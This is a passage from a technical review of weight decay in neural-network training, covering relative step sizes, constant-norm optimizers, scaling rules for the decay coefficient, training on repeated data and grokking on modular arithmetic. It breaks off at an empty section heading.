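Memorization is a much smaller problem when training makes a single pass over the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters for 50,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Training and validation loss were almost equal even without decay, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent. The final training loss was still lower with λ at 0.1 or 0.3 than without decay, although it was higher for much of the run and fell below only towards the end.

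A standard bound for SGD on a linear model shows how larger steps can produce this pattern. After t steps, the excess loss is at most about

(1 − ημ)ᵗ·D + ησ²

where D is the squared distance from the starting weights to the best ones, μ is the lowest curvature of the loss and σ² measures the gradient noise. If the first term has fallen to 37% of D, doubling η would have reduced it to about 14%, but it would also have doubled the noise term. Decay keeps the relative steps larger, so the model makes faster progress and suffers more noise. The progress becomes visible when the learning rate falls and takes the noise with it.

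To test this, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate η at every step so that η/‖w‖ matched that of a run with decay. The whole loss curve then matched too, but only when they stored numbers in the 32-bit format float32. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves time and memory, the adjusted run diverged midway. Bfloat16 has 7 bits for the fraction, compared with 23 in float32, so its values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart.

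The instability also appeared with an ordinary learning rate. When they lengthened the texts from 256 to 1,024 tokens and set η to 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training and did not recover. The float32 run remained stable. Lowering η to 0.0006 also prevented the divergence but slowed training. With decay, training was stable at 0.001 and reached a lower final loss. Kosson and colleagues also saw GPT-2 training without decay eventually diverge in bfloat16. This stabilizing benefit is separate from the effect of larger steps, because matching the step size did not reproduce it.

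### Is decay never useful as a regularizer?

In the abstract of their 2023 version, Andriushchenko and colleagues claimed that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", meaning a term that helps by penalizing some functions more than others. The 2024 abstract repeats the claim, but that version's conclusion has "seldom" instead of "never".

The evidence on rank counts against "never", but not decisively. A query-key product in attention is not scale-invariant unless the network normalizes its queries and keys. Doubling it doubles the attention scores and changes the output, so an L2 penalty can favor some functions over others. In experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues, decay lowered the rank of these products, but larger relative steps could have produced the small gain in loss that came with it.

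The tests of spectral weight decay on noisy labels are better evidence, but they concern a different penalty. The K-FAC results also suggest a real limit on the network's function. "Seldom" therefore fairly describes one-pass language-model training, but "never" is too strong. A direct test would compare the ranks of two models trained with the same relative step sizes, one with weight decay and one without.

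### How closely step size predicts the loss

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made the matching test much more precise. It defines the effective learning rate of a matrix as η divided by the matrix's norm, which is proportional to the relative step size if c stays constant. In 26 comparisons, the researchers gave two runs very different learning rates and forced the weight norms to differ by the same factor, so that the two effective learning rates matched at every step. The models had between 100 million and one billion parameters and used AdamW, Muon or Signum, an optimizer that uses only the signs of the averaged gradients.

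The loss curves differed by a median of 0.0025 nats, and the average difference over a run never exceeded 0.005. By comparison, changing only the random starting weights of a 124-million-parameter model made a difference of 0.011, and changing only the order of the data made one of 0.016. Liu and colleagues also compared a run at λ = 0.1 with a run that had no decay but a learning rate adjusted to match. The average difference was 0.0048, so almost all of decay's effect on the training loss came through the step size.

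They also found that small weights at the end of training are not valuable in themselves. In one run, they kept the weight norm close to that of a run with λ = 0.3 for most of training, then let it grow faster. The final loss was lower than with weight decay. The late growth made the steps smaller relative to the weights, much as a faster drop in the learning rate would have.

The close match depends on the network's design. Without normalization of queries and keys, the average difference rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052. When the researchers also fixed the gains, the trainable multipliers in the normalization layers, it rose to 0.018. Fixing the gains should have improved the match, because it brings the network closer to exact scale invariance. Liu and colleagues leave open why it didn't. They limit their claim to the loss, since models with equal loss curves may differ in their weights, internal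 signals and performance on other tasks. Their result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of decay on rank.

### Fixing the norm directly

If weight decay mainly works by controlling the norm of the weights, an optimizer could hold that norm constant instead. Kosson and colleagues modified existing optimizers to do this. Each neuron's weights keep their starting norm and rotate at the rate the equilibrium formula gives for the chosen η and λ. The table compares this approach with AdamW. BLEU measures translation quality, and higher is better.

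| Task | AdamW | AdamW with λ = 0 | Constant norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 72.1% | 69.3% | 72.5% after light tuning |
| German-English translation, BLEU | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.7 after light tuning |
| GPT-2 on Wikitext, perplexity | 19.6 | unstable | 19.0 |
| GPT-2 on OpenWebText, loss | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |

Keeping the norms constant preserved the benefits of weight decay in each case, including stability on Wikitext, but the translation score was only 20.0 before tuning. The original λ for translation was so low that the AdamW run never came near its equilibrium, where the relative steps would have been tiny. The run with constant norms took those tiny steps from the start.

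Hyperball, the method of Wen and colleagues, also fixes the length of each update. For a weight matrix W with starting norm R and an optimizer's update u, it takes the step

W ← R·N(W − ηR·N(u))

where N rescales a matrix to norm one. The learning rate is now the relative step size itself, so η = 0.01 turns the weights by about 0.01 radians if the update is at right angles to them. Wen and colleagues apply Hyperball to the attention and feed-forward matrices, and train embeddings and gains with ordinary Adam because the norms of those parameters can carry information.

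In models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, compared with about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. With Hyperball, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across networks of different width or depth, compared with two to four under weight decay. On a public speed benchmark for small language models, Hyperball cut the number of steps Adam needed from 5,625 to 4,875, but Muon needed 3,325 steps with either method.

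Wen and colleagues consider Hyperball a proof of concept that developers can do without weight decay. Hyperball removes the coefficient λ, but it still shrinks the old weights at each step. An update of relative size r at right angles to the weights increases their norm from R to R√(1 + r²), and returning them to norm R multiplies them by about 1 − r²/2. If r equals √(2ηλ), the equilibrium value under weight decay, this factor is 1 − ηλ. With the relative step of 0.0077 from the earlier example, Hyperball would multiply the old weights by about 0.99997 at each step, just as weight decay does. Old updates still fade, so any reduction in rank that depends on this fading should persist.

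### What a separate decay coefficient still adds

Under weight decay, the weight norm changes during training, so the relative step size varies with the norm as well as with the learning-rate schedule. Keeping the norm constant removes this extra variation. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, found that at a constant learning rate, the effective learning rate of Muon with weight decay fell quickly as the weights grew, while that of Muon with Hyperball stayed nearly level. They could make each version behave like the other by changing only the learning-rate schedule. They conclude that Hyperball's advantage comes mainly from its step sizes rather than from better update directions.

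Which method works better can therefore depend on the learning-rate schedule. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) compares holding weight norms constant with using weight decay under two common schedules. Constant norms started behind but finished ahead when the learning rate fell gradually along a cosine curve. When the rate stayed level for most of the run and fell only at the end, constant norms were behind throughout and finished with a substantially higher loss. Growing weights had gradually reduced the step size, which the level schedule did not do. A developer who removes decay without revising the schedule may get a worse model.

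Some developers keep weight decay and tune its effects directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing the effective learning rate and the steady-state norm in two separate sweeps, instead of searching over every combination of η and λ. The choice of norm still matters because transformers are not exactly scale-invariant.

Where the scale of the weights affects the output, λ sets a trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the weights small, and training can reach a different balance in each layer. If the weight norms are held constant, the starting weights fix each layer's scale, unless a trainable gain can restore it. The norms of embeddings and other unconstrained parameters can still change, so an L2 penalty on them can still affect the function.

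## How strong weight decay should be

A developer who uses one decay coefficient λ throughout training (static decay) can try several values and keep the one that gives the lowest loss on held-out in-distribution data. As λ increases from zero, this loss usually falls to a minimum and then rises. The best λ depends on the learning rate, the batch size, the amount of data and the number of passes over it.

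### Too little decay and too much

Linear regression with an L2 penalty shows what goes wrong at the two ends of the U. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, worked out the expected test error for inputs that vary equally in all directions. For one direction, let γ² be the sum of the squared inputs along it over all training examples, σ² the variance of the label noise, and b the average squared size of the true weights. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, this direction adds

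(λ²b + σ²γ²) / (γ² + λ)²

to the test error. The part with λ²b is underfitting, because decay has shrunk a weight that the model needs. The part with σ²γ² is overfitting, because the weight has absorbed noise. With b and σ² both equal to 1, the formula gives these errors:

| Amount of data in the direction (γ²) | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
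| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0165 |

Weight decay is essential when data are scarce, but when data are plentiful it brings almost no benefit and too much of it does harm. The best λ is σ²/b in every row, the value Krogh and Hertz found in 1991. Neural networks are usually trained to minimize the average loss per example instead of the sum, so this λ has to be divided by the number of examples, which makes the best coefficient inversely proportional to the size of the data set.

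The first row also helps explain double descent. As a model grows, its test error can fall, rise to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit the training data, and then fall again. Near the peak, some directions have a γ² close to zero, and fitting label noise along them produces huge weights. More training examples can even make a model worse if they bring it closer to the peak.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, in their linear setting, expected test error never rises as training examples are added, provided λ is set to its best value. They proved a similar result for increasing model size, and found that a well-tuned penalty removed the peak in test error in convolutional networks. Even with the best λ, more examples can increase the error on some data, as in their counterexample where the noise differs between examples.

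### Averaging over past updates

AdamW doesn't minimize a penalized loss, so the formula above doesn't apply to it directly. Wang and Aitchison showed that its weights average past updates over a time scale of 1/(ηλ) steps, and the best λ depends on this time scale. A longer time scale smooths out more of the noise between batches but also retains updates from when the network was worse. A time scale that is too long or too short can therefore raise the loss even when no example repeats, so the U-shaped curve doesn't require overfitting.

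In a fully scale-invariant network, λ affects training almost entirely through the time scale. Wang and Aitchison proved that two runs compute the same function at every step if they have the same ηλ and the same ratio of learning rate to initialization scale, and if Adam's small constant ε is scaled to match.

With n training examples and batches of size B, one epoch has n/B steps, so the time scale in epochs is B/(ηλn). Wang and Aitchison conjectured that the best time scale in epochs stays about the same as the data set grows. They tested this by training a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer to classify images, using 80,000 to 1.28 million downscaled ImageNet images. Each run lasted 100 epochs, and λ ranged from 0.001 to 1,000. The best λ fell steeply as the data set grew, while the best time scale changed much less.

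With Wang and Aitchison's batches of 100 and η = 0.001, a λ of 0.1 averages over 12.5 epochs of the smallest data set but only 0.8 epochs of the largest. Averaging over 12.5 epochs of the largest would require a λ of about 0.006. They saw the same pattern in a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for about four epochs on a quarter, half and all of OpenWebText, though they ran each setting only once.

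Width also affects how strong weight decay should be, because many developers follow a set of scaling rules called μP. These rules lower the learning rate in inverse proportion to a network's width, which is meant to let a base learning rate tuned on a narrow network work for a wide one. But if λ stays the same, doubling the width doubles the time scale, so Wang and Aitchison recommend doubling λ as well. Without this correction, the best base learning rate for their image classifiers shifted considerably with width.

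### Batch size and data in a single pass

When a model sees each text only once, it is more useful to measure the time scale as a share of the whole run. With B tokens per batch and D tokens in total, the run has D/B steps, and the share is

τ = B/(ηλD)

where η is the peak learning rate. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. (Researchers often call about 20 compute-optimal, because it gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation.) For a model with N parameters, the best share was close to

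τ = 1.084·(D/N)^(−0.527)

The fit had an R² of 0.975, where 1 would be perfect. By this formula, the weights should average over 22% of the run at 20 tokens per parameter, 6.6% at 200 and 2.5% at 1,280. The formula also worked well for four settings that Bergsma and colleagues had left out of the fit, including one with 3.3 billion parameters. Solving for λ gives

λ = B·(D/N)^0.527 / (1.084·ηD)

For example, their model with 610 million parameters trains on 12.1 billion tokens with a peak learning rate of about 0.002. With batches of 252 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the run has about 23,400 steps. The weights should average over 22% of them, or about 5,200 steps, which requires a λ of just under 0.1. If the batch size doubles to 504 sequences, the run has only 11,700 steps and the average should cover about 2,600. At the same learning rate, λ must then double to just under 0.2. If λ stayed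 the same, the average would cover 45% of the run.

In this model, as the batch size grew from 63 to 2,016 sequences, the best λ rose in proportion. Beyond a critical batch size, extra examples add little new information, and the best λ levels off or falls. The table shows how much tuning λ improved the validation loss (in nats) at a fixed learning rate.

| Sequences per batch | Loss with λ = 0.1 | Loss with best λ |
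|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 504 | 2.573 | 2.570 |
| 2,016 | 2.649 | 2.637 |
| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

As the formula predicts, 0.1 was a good choice at 252 sequences. Even at extreme batch sizes, tuning λ lowered the loss by only 0.016 to 0.032. The gain at 504 sequences is about as large as the variation between random seeds that Bergsma and colleagues measured in a smaller model. At ordinary batch sizes, a rough estimate of λ is therefore nearly as good as the optimum. Tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes, partly because high learning rates made training unstable.

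### Where the scaling rules disagree

If the amount of data doubles while the model, batch size and learning rate stay the same, the formula from Bergsma and colleagues lowers λ by 28%, whereas averaging over a constant share of the run would halve it. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) points out that the *Power Lines* fit implies that the number of tokens in the average grows roughly with the square root of D. Wang and Aitchison trained their image classifiers and language models for several passes over the data, which may explain part of the difference.

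*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) recommends lowering both η and λ in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of training. This rule for λ looks almost the same as Bergsma and colleagues' rule, but they keep η fixed. When both fall as 1/√T, their product falls as 1/T, so the average covers a constant share of the run. Rules for λ therefore can't be compared unless they also specify the learning rate.

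The rules also differ on how λ should change with width. Doubling a transformer's width roughly quadruples its parameters and, under μP, halves its learning rate. With the same data and batch size, Wang and Aitchison would double λ. The formula from Bergsma and colleagues leaves λ almost unchanged, because having fewer tokens per parameter offsets the lower learning rate.

Han and colleagues partly tested how more data changes the best λ, using one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models. The best λ was 0.6 at 20 tokens per parameter. At 140, 0.1 beat 0.3 and 1.0. Starting from 0.6, the *Power Lines* formula predicts about 0.24 at 140, while keeping the weight-decay timescale a constant share of the run predicts 0.09. The result slightly favors the lower prediction, but three values of λ are too few to be conclusive. The λ with the lowest pretraining loss also may not give the best model after fine-tuning.

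Bergsma and colleagues used one data set, one context length, one shape of learning-rate schedule and one optimizer, AdamW. Other optimizers may need other rules. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) derives one rule for Muon that keeps λ fixed and raises the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch size multiplies ηλ by about 1.4 instead of 2. *Optimistic Dual Averaging Unifies Modern Optimizers* (2026) proposes a method that avoids retuning λ for each training length, and reports better results than Muon gets with its best λ.

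In short runs, λ may hardly matter. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) compares λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 over 2,000 steps, fewer than the decay time scale for its wider models. At the standard learning rate, the loss differed by at most 0.4%, and decay helped in only two of six cases. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) also found no significant benefit from decay over 2,000 steps and one billion tokens. Such tests can't show whether decay would help in a longer run.

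### When the data repeat

Much stronger decay can help when a model goes through a small data set many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. For each model size, they searched for the best combination of λ, learning rate and number of epochs. They stopped when changing any one of these by a step, such as doubling or halving λ, no longer lowered the validation loss. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows and the batch size, which was 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

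| Parameters | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best λ | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Time scale in epochs | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The best weight decay coefficient λ is up to 32 times the common value of 0.1 and seems to grow steadily with model size. But the larger models also had a lower learning rate η. The product ηλ varied by only a factor of two, compared with four for λ, and was highest for the model with 300 million parameters. Part of the rise in λ therefore makes up for the lower learning rate.

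Repeating data greatly raises the best λ. For a 300-million-parameter model trained on 3.2 billion different tokens, the *Power Lines* formula gives a λ of about 0.09. When the model instead made 16 passes over the same 200 million tokens, the best value was 1.6, about 18 times as high. The formula comes from runs in which the model had little chance to memorize its data, but a model that sees the same text 16 times can learn accidental details of it.

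With weight decay λ fixed at 0.1, Kim and colleagues saw clear overfitting. Too many epochs raised the validation loss while the training loss kept falling, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even with the best learning rate and number of epochs for each. When they also tuned λ for each model, the loss fell steadily with model size, much as in the linear theory of double descent. It did not fall steadily when they used the smallest model's best λ, 0.8, for all sizes.

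Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another example of weak decay in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens with λ = 0.033. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of the 100 epochs. Combining three changes (replacing some input tokens at random, reading some texts backwards and sometimes predicting a token further ahead) lowered the minimum to 3.805, so stronger decay is not the only remedy for overfitting.

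Other studies from 2026 confirm that repeated data call for stronger decay. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best λ rose with the number of epochs and reached 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, compared λ = 0.1 with λ = 1.0 and kept the other settings the same. They trained models with 15 million to one billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. In the simplest version of their formula, repeating data adds

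P·R·N/U

to the loss, where R is the number of extra epochs, N the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and P a constant that they fitted. The stronger decay lowered P by about 70%. At λ = 1.0, 15 extra epochs therefore cost as much as 4.5 extra epochs at λ = 0.1. But the stronger decay gave a lower total loss only above a certain amount of computation. With few passes there is little overfitting to prevent, and a λ of 1.0 can hold the model back.

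The benefit may also disappear when training starts from an existing model. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that λ had only a small, noisy effect in fine-tuning. It also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that weight decay didn't help when they continued pretraining on limited data.

### Comparing coefficients fairly

A comparison of λ values should use the same model, training data, number of epochs, batch size and optimizer, and exempt the same parameters from decay. Keeping the learning rate fixed too shows how changing λ affects one particular training recipe. Finding the best recipe requires tuning both, because a different λ may need a different learning rate. With repeated data, the number of epochs also needs tuning, because stronger decay lets a model benefit from more passes.

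Each run should also finish its learning-rate schedule. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the loss fell more slowly at first with strong decay and dropped below that of the λ = 0.1 run only near the end, so stopping both runs early would have led to the wrong choice. Repeating runs with different random seeds shows which differences are too small to matter. For the best 300-million-parameter setting, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.008 nats, so a gap of 0.005 nats between two single runs would mean little.

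Giving two methods the same λ doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, do better on repeated data than ordinary models, which predict the next token. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million different tokens. With λ = 0.1 for both, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger decay and a retuned learning rate and number of epochs, the ordinary model reached 3.42. The diffusion model reached 3.48 with the same strong decay, though its reported loss is an upper limit on the true value. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from using too little decay for the ordinary model.

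The same problem affects published defaults. Kim and colleagues trace the common λ of 0.1 to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. This value is close to the best for the 610-million-parameter model above, with batches of 252 sequences and a learning rate of about 0.002. Keeping the same time scale at a learning rate of 0.0003 would require a λ of about 0.64. With repeated data, the best value may be higher still, and a library that defines λ differently would need a different number. To reuse a published λ, a developer therefore needs to know the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the number of tokens and epochs, and how the software applies the decay.

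## From memorizing to generalizing: weight decay and grokking

How much weight decay helps also depends on how long training lasts, and this is clearest in small arithmetic tasks. A network can fit all its training examples within a thousand steps, get most test examples wrong for tens of thousands more, and then learn to answer nearly all the test examples correctly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave this delayed jump its name.

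The usual task is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with p hours. With p = 97, the sum of 50 and 60 is 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. There are 97² = 9,409 pairs of numbers. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, trains on some of the pairs, and is tested on the rest. Random guessing would get about 1% right.

Power and colleagues found that test accuracy could rise from chance to 100% well after a network had overfitted, and that networks needed more training when the training set was smaller. In a typical run from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), a two-layer network trained on 20% of the pairs had memorized them by step 1,000. Its test accuracy stayed near 20% for thousands of steps and passed 99% only at step 33,000. The test pairs were a random part of the same table, so this was in-distribution generalization. The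 result doesn't show whether a network can combine familiar rules in new ways.

### Two ways to fit the same table

A network can fit the training pairs by storing each answer separately, which doesn't help with new pairs, or by learning a rule that works for all of them. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had grokked modular addition. The network turned each number into a rotation around a circle, combined the two rotations, and read the answer from the final angle. Because a full turn returns to the starting point, the final angle gives the remainder.

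The circuit-competition account compares how much weight these two solutions need. (A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out a computation.) A lookup table needs more weight for every additional training pair, while the rule needs about the same amount regardless of the number of pairs. Varma and colleagues therefore argued in 2023 that the rule needs less weight than the lookup table above a critical number of training pairs, as Ootani (2026) recounts in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*. The network memorizes first because it can store each answer independently, whereas the parts of the rule are of little use until they fit together. Weight decay then shifts weight from the lookup table to the rule.

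A reader's comment on the online post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* illustrates this with a model that has 101 weights. Suppose there are 100 training examples, all with a target of 1. Example i has its own weight mᵢ, all examples share a weight g, and the output is mᵢ + g. Setting every mᵢ to 1 and g to 0 memorizes the examples with a squared norm of 100, while setting g to 1 and every mᵢ to 0 fits them with a squared norm of 1. A new example's own weight is still zero, so its output is g.

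Adam moves all the weights at about the same speed, so if they start at zero, they all reach 1/2. The training outputs are then perfect, but the output for a new example is only 0.5. Weight decay now shrinks all 101 weights by the same fraction, so every training output drops slightly below 1. Gradient descent then raises g in response to all 100 errors, but raises each mᵢ in response to only its own error. Overall, g rises and each mᵢ falls until g is 100/101 and each mᵢ is 1/101.

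The change in g is gradual, but test accuracy can still jump because the network gets an example right only once the correct answer has the highest score. If many test examples reach that point at about the same time, accuracy rises steeply. Google PAIR, a group that publishes visual explainers, describes a similar case in a small network whose input included distracting digits. Most of the weights moved smoothly from one solution to the other, and the test loss dropped sharply when weight decay removed the last weights connected to the distracting digits.

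Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained grokking by a mismatch between the training loss and the test loss. The training loss typically looks like an L when plotted against the weight norm, while the test loss looks like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data while its test loss is still high, and weight decay slowly brings the norm down to where both losses are low. They used this explanation to induce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks. They attributed how dramatic grokking is on arithmetic tasks to representation learning, meaning changes in how the network represents its inputs.

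### Why the delay grows as 1/(ηλ)

The length of the delay is easy to derive for the model with 101 weights. Fitting the training data fixes every sum mᵢ + g at 1, but leaves one direction free, in which g rises while all the mᵢ fall. The training loss is flat in that direction, so under plain gradient descent only decay moves the weights along it. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηλ. After t steps,

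g = 0.990 − 0.490·exp(−ηλt)

This reaches 0.95 when ηλt is about 2.5. With η = 0.001, that takes 2,500 steps if λ is 1 and 25,000 if λ is 0.1. Krogh and Hertz described this process for linear networks in 1991.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, worked out the general case for linear models trained on squared error with momentum. The delay depends on the directions that leave every training output unchanged but change outputs elsewhere. If d is the initial distance from the final weights along these directions, and r is the distance at which the model generalizes well enough, an L2 penalty gives a delay of about

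((1 − β)/(ηλ))·ln(d/r)

where β is the momentum factor. Decoupled decay acts outside the momentum, so the factor 1 − β disappears. With β = 0.9 and the same λ, decoupled decay therefore takes ten times as long.

Kim also measured the delay on modular addition. It grew as (1 − β)/(ηλ) to the power 1.01, almost exactly as predicted. However, the theory does not cover grokking without decay, feature learning, or optimizers such as Adam, and it does not explain why the jump is abrupt.

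Another derivation follows the weight norm. If the gradient is negligible once the network has memorized its training data, each step multiplies the squared norm by (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ. Shrinking the squared norm from V₁ at memorization to V₂ after generalization then takes

ln(V₁/V₂)/(2ηλ)

steps. Doubling λ halves this time only if it doesn't also change the two norms.

### Testing the law

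Truong, Truong and colleagues tested a law of this form on one-layer transformers in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026). They used p = 97, half of the pairs for training, AdamW with η = 0.001, and ten random seeds for each λ. They counted a network as having memorized when its training accuracy reached 99%, and as having generalized when its test accuracy did. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their averages, compare the delay after memorization with the time that decay alone would need to shrink the squared norm to its later value.

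| λ | Runs that generalized | Mean step of generalization | Delay after memorization | Delay predicted from decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | – | – |
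| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the formula matches the delay to within about 20%. The delay fell about twelvefold over this range, but the step at which the network generalized fell only sixfold, because it includes the time needed to memorize, which rose from about 600 to 1,100 steps.

The failures at λ = 0.01 and below are little evidence against weak decay, because those runs lasted only 15,000 steps. The delay at λ = 0.1 suggests that a network with λ = 0.01 would need around 120,000 steps. Over 15,000 steps at λ = 0.01, decay alone would reduce the squared norm by only about a quarter.

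Strong decay seems to fail for another reason. In the λ = 2 runs, it probably kept the networks from fitting even the training data until late. The squared norm was about 600 both at memorization and at the end, so these networks never reached a memorized solution with large weights. The formula would therefore give no delay, yet the three successful runs took more than 40,000 steps on average.

The law fits the data less well when the learning rate varies. At λ = 1, lowering η from 0.002 to 0.0001 should have made generalization take 20 times as long, but it took about 120 times as long, going from 840 steps to about 100,000. Truong and colleagues fit a straight line to the times against 1/η and report an R² of 0.92. But that line gives negative times for the two highest learning rates, so it is weak support for the law.

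In another task, sparse parity, networks have to tell whether a few relevant inputs contain an even or odd number of ones. The norm of the weights grew during training, and the networks generalized without delay. This fits the idea that grokking requires a memorized solution with larger weights than the general one.

Other studies also find that weight decay helps only within a limited range of strengths. Ootani trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10. As λ increased, the share of runs that generalized rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. Manir and Rupa found that too little or too much decay prevented grokking.

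Single runs are unreliable evidence in this area. In 49 of 300 comparisons by Ootani, changing only the number of processor threads reversed the outcome, because it changed the order of additions and so the rounding errors. The overall success rate did not detectably change. Even with ten seeds, Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points as noise.

### What changes during the delay

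*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) is a follow-up by the group that ran the λ sweep. Once the networks had memorized the training data, the researchers turned off weight decay in three runs, held the weight norm fixed in three others, and left three unchanged. Only the unchanged runs generalized. In the six failed runs, the weights turned only 10 to 13 degrees from their direction at memorization, compared with about 47 degrees in successful runs by the time they generalized.

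At least in this setup, then, continued decay drives the network away from its memorized solution. Multiplying all weights by 0.9 at memorization did not clearly change the delay, so smaller weights alone don't seem to explain the effect, although with three seeds a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. Holding the norm at its large value also keeps each update small relative to the weights, so these interventions can't separate the effect of a smaller norm from that of larger relative steps. In work by Yıldırım that the follow-up cites, preventing the network from changing the magnitude of its weights made grokking start 20 times earlier, so a fixed norm is not always an obstacle.

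The follow-up also corrects the earlier account of how the weights shrink. Under AdamW, the squared norm fell at only about a quarter of the rate 2ηλ, because the optimizer's updates keep adding length. But networks generalized when it had fallen from about 11,900 to 2,500, well before it reached its final value. The slower shrinkage and the earlier generalization partly cancel, which helps explain why the simple formula works so well in the table. The researchers measured the shrinkage rate and the squared norm at which networks generalized in one setting, then used them to predict the delays of 26 other runs. The average error was 17.7%, across delays that varied by a factor of 41.

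Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, offer an explanation of how decay turns the weights towards the rule. An L2 penalty keeps a network from fitting its targets exactly. Let Λ be how strongly the outputs respond to small weight changes along some pattern in the data. For a two-layer network trained on squared error, the share of that pattern left unfitted is about

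2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

in units that absorb the scale of the loss. With λ = 0.01, this is 2% for a pattern with Λ = 1, but 50% for one with Λ = 0.02. Linear regression with an L2 penalty behaves in the same way.

In a linear model, the responses Λ are fixed. In a neural network, the remaining error can change them. Pracher and colleagues argue that it strengthens the periodic patterns that the rule for modular addition needs, while decay weakens them. For one such pattern, their simplified equation is

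dΛ/dt = 2λ·(c/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

where c is a positive constant that combines the size of the pattern with how strongly its error feeds back on Λ. The whole right-hand side is multiplied by λ, and each training step advances t in proportion to η. For weak decay, the time needed to reach a given Λ therefore grows as 1/(ηλ).

The equation also accounts for why networks fail to generalize when decay is strong. Growth stops when Λ reaches √(λ² + c) − λ, which falls as λ rises. If c is 1 and the network needs Λ = 0.8 to generalize, any λ above 0.225 prevents it from reaching that value. With λ just below 0.225, the network can generalize, but very slowly.

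Pracher and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 23. They trained 7,560 two-layer networks for 24,000 steps each, one per point on an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates η and decay coefficients λ. At weak decay, the boundary between networks that only memorized and those that generalized followed η ∝ 1/λ, and turned upward near the cutoff. Among networks that eventually reached 90% test accuracy, the time to reach 10% was proportional to 1/(ηλ). A grid of 1,890 one-block transformers showed the same scaling, with 80% as the threshold. Pracher and colleagues fitted the constants of the boundary curves to the results, so the grids test only the shape of the predictions, not their absolute values.

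The timing also doesn't prove that decay works by changing the network's features, because linear models, whose features never change, can show the same 1/(ηλ) scaling, as Pracher and colleagues point out. They have more direct evidence from a network trained on addition modulo 97. The periodic patterns in its responses became sharper between steps 3,000 and 20,000, even though training accuracy was flat for much of that time.

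### Can networks grok without decay?

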